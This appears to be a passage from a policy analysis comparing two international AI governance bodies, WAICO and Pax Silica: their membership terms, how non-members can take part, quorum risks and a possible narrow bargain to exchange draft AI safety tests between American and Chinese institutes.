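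Pax Silica makes chip controls more effective because a company that cannot buy from one participant will find it harder to buy from another. It can also reward participants. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million and plans a trial system in Panama's ports to speed up shipments from trusted suppliers. But the participants coordinate to keep technology from rivals, so a rival has nothing obvious to gain by meeting their standards. If the partnership offered trade to any country that verifiably tested its AI models, it would resemble the Montreal Protocol more closely.

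### What each body offers non-members

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty that needs three ratifications | Nonbinding declaration |
| Participants | 38 signatories | 25 signatories, ten of which signed the San Francisco Declaration |
| Status short of full participation | No observer or associate status in the agreement as Magliveras describes it | More than 12 affiliate countries at the June summit, and a separate statement for Taiwan |
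| Possible role for other states | Funding, and probably paid services | No general procedure announced |
| Right to comment before decisions | None announced | None announced |

WAICO makes little provision for states that want to work with it without joining. According to Magliveras, the agreement lets the organisation accept money from outside governments and companies if its Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. It can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to non-members. However, a donor or customer has no right to see a proposal before the Council adopts it. WAICO may also cooperate with other international organisations, so the network of safety institutes might be able to arrange to exchange drafts with it.

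The Council could create such a right in its rules of procedure, and the countries that ratify first may write those rules. If there were only three members, two could form a quorum and adopt a decision if consensus failed. China and one partner could then decide how the organisation treats the United States before most signatories had a vote.

Pax Silica has more grades of participation. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement, which let participants include a major chip producer without having it sign with them. Tanner and colleagues report that the affiliates took part in the June summit, but participants have not published what else affiliates may do. China has no status in the partnership, and its officials would have to learn about a planned restriction from the press or from a friendly participant.

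The two bodies do not formally exclude each other's participants. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az reported that China invited the European Commission to join WAICO in October, after the EU had joined Pax Silica. It is unclear how the Commission could accept, since the agreement opens membership to states. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes and was among WAICO's first signatories.

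The United States has considered making countries choose between the two groups. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI against "duplicative initiatives". The Next Web reports that the letter did not name China or WAICO and had not been sent in the weeks after WAICO's launch. If the letter persuaded countries to leave WAICO, China would have fewer partners to fall back on. But it might instead drive away countries such as Kenya, which can take part in both groups and tell each what the other is planning.

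American companies already have the chips and many of the best models, so WAICO can offer the United States little except access to its members' markets and a chance to comment on their standards. It also has little to withdraw if the United States breaks a promise. The most plausible bargain is a narrow one in which American institutes comment on WAICO's draft tests and Chinese institutes comment on the network's, with either side free to stop if the other does.
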